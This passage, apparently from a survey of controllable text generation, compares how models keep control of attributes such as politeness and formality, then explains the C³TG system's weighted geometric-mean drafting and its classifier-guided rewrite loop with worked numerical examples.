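| Politeness (clarity) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

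Every correlation fell, but by very different amounts. The correlation for formality barely changed, while Gemma lost most of its control over clarity. Qwen's correlations fell less than Gemma's on most attributes, so the interference depends on the model as well as on the pair of attributes.

The high correlations for single attributes are consistent with the weak slopes that Zhang and colleagues found, because correlation here measures only the order of the texts. A model that wrote five stories, each very slightly funnier than the one before, would score 1 even if the funniest was hardly funny.

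Zhang and colleagues' sliders combine attributes by adding a λ · F term for each one, much as PPLM adds its scores. Each attribute has its own strength but requires another run of the model at every token. The sum does not account for conflicts between attributes.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C³TG*, deal with conflicts by checking the text and rewriting it. Their system offers 17 attributes of emotion, style, tone and topic, and the user gives each chosen attribute a target between 0 and 1. For the first draft, the system uses copies of Llama 2, a 2023 model, each fine-tuned for a different kind of attribute. It draws each token from a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities:

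P(x) ∝ ∏ Qᵢ(x)^(λᵢ/Λ), where Λ = Σ λᵢ

Suppose the joy model gives "grinned" a probability of 0.20 and the formal model gives it 0.05. With weights of 0.9 and 0.3, the exponents are 0.75 and 0.25, and the result is 0.14 before rescaling. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same result, because only their ratio matters. The draft therefore reflects which attribute is more important but not how strong either should be.

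The rewriting stage adjusts the strength of each attribute. Classifiers score the draft, and the system computes an error with two parts: how far each attribute is from its target, and how far the attributes that should have stayed the same have moved since the last version. Suppose the targets are 0.9 for joy and 0.3 for formality, and the draft scores 0.6 and 0.3. With all weights equal to 1, its error is 0.3. A rewrite that raises joy to 0.85 but lowers formality to 0.1 is closer to the targets, with a total distance of 0.25, but the unwanted change in formality adds 0.2, so the error rises to 0.45.

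Another copy of Llama 2 turns these scores into a new request, such as to increase humor slightly while keeping the theme of courage. The system repeats this in up to three stages per round and returns the version with the lowest error if none meets the required threshold. Li and colleagues report better accuracy, fluency and variety than earlier methods. They say the system needs no resource-intensive changes to the model, but it requires several fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 for the draft, a classifier for each attribute, and repeated rewrites of the whole text.
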